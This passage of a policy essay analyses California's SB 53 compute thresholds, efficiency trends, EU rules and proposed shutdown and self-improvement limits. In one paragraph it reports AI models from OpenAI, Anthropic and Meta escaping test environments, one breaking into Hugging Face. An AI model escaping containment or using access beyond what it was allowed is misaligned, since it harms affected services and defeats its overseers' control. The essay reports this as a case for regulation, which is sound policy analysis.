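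Anthropic must still publish a safety framework under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above 10^26, because that duty falls on the company. But SB 53 also requires a report at the launch of each new frontier model, and many of the year's Claude models would not need one. Kaplan's remark about estimates raises a problem for the third of California's criteria, because if outsiders have been overestimating Anthropic's compute, they have probably misjudged which of its models the law covers.

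The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise praises the law's clarity, says efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 would take about 3.5 × 10^25 two years later. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year, at which the same model would take 2.8 × 10^24 operations, below even the European line. The leading companies may still cross the lines because they use efficiency gains to build stronger models, but a company two years behind them could match today's best models without coming near those lines.

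A model's danger also depends on what it is for. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small model of that kind could help design a pathogen.

The EU has more ways than California to correct its compute threshold. The threshold is ten times lower, providers can argue that a model above it should not be covered, and the Commission can add models below it and must adjust it when technology changes. Each of these brings back some of the doubt that a fixed number removes. California's threshold is more certain, but changing it requires the legislature to act. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a law that mostly requires publication, because covering too few models for a year means some reports are missing. It would be a poor tradeoff if the law decided which models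 were safe to release.

A clear line also gives developers an incentive to train just below it. They have no reason to admit this, and outsiders would struggle to detect it if compute estimates are as unreliable as Kaplan suggests. Kaplan's own figures don't look like avoidance, since in many cases Anthropic used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and a company aiming at the line would stop just short of it. Anthropic would also gain little from keeping one model under the line if another had already crossed it. The incentive is stronger for a company that has never trained a frontier model, and in Europe, where the heaviest duties apply to each model separately.

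Another weakness appeared in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Companies generally have to report a loss of control within 15 days if it leads to injuries or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes days later. OpenAI's disclosure is only modest evidence that companies disclose more than a clear rule requires, because Hugging Face might have made the attack public in any case.

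OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, then asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. A critic told Fortune that smaller competitors might struggle with the cost. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the choice of which companies to cover will shape California's approach for years.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks a model's ability more closely than compute does, but Kaplan cautions that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A regulator would also have to rely on the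 developer's own measurements of loss, whereas it can at least check a claim about compute against the chips a company owns or rents.

California may rely less on thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals that November for baseline standards covering all AI companies, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Developers already use models to write most of their code and run some of their experiments. A limit on self-improvement would therefore have to define how much human involvement is enough, which cannot be done by counting training operations.
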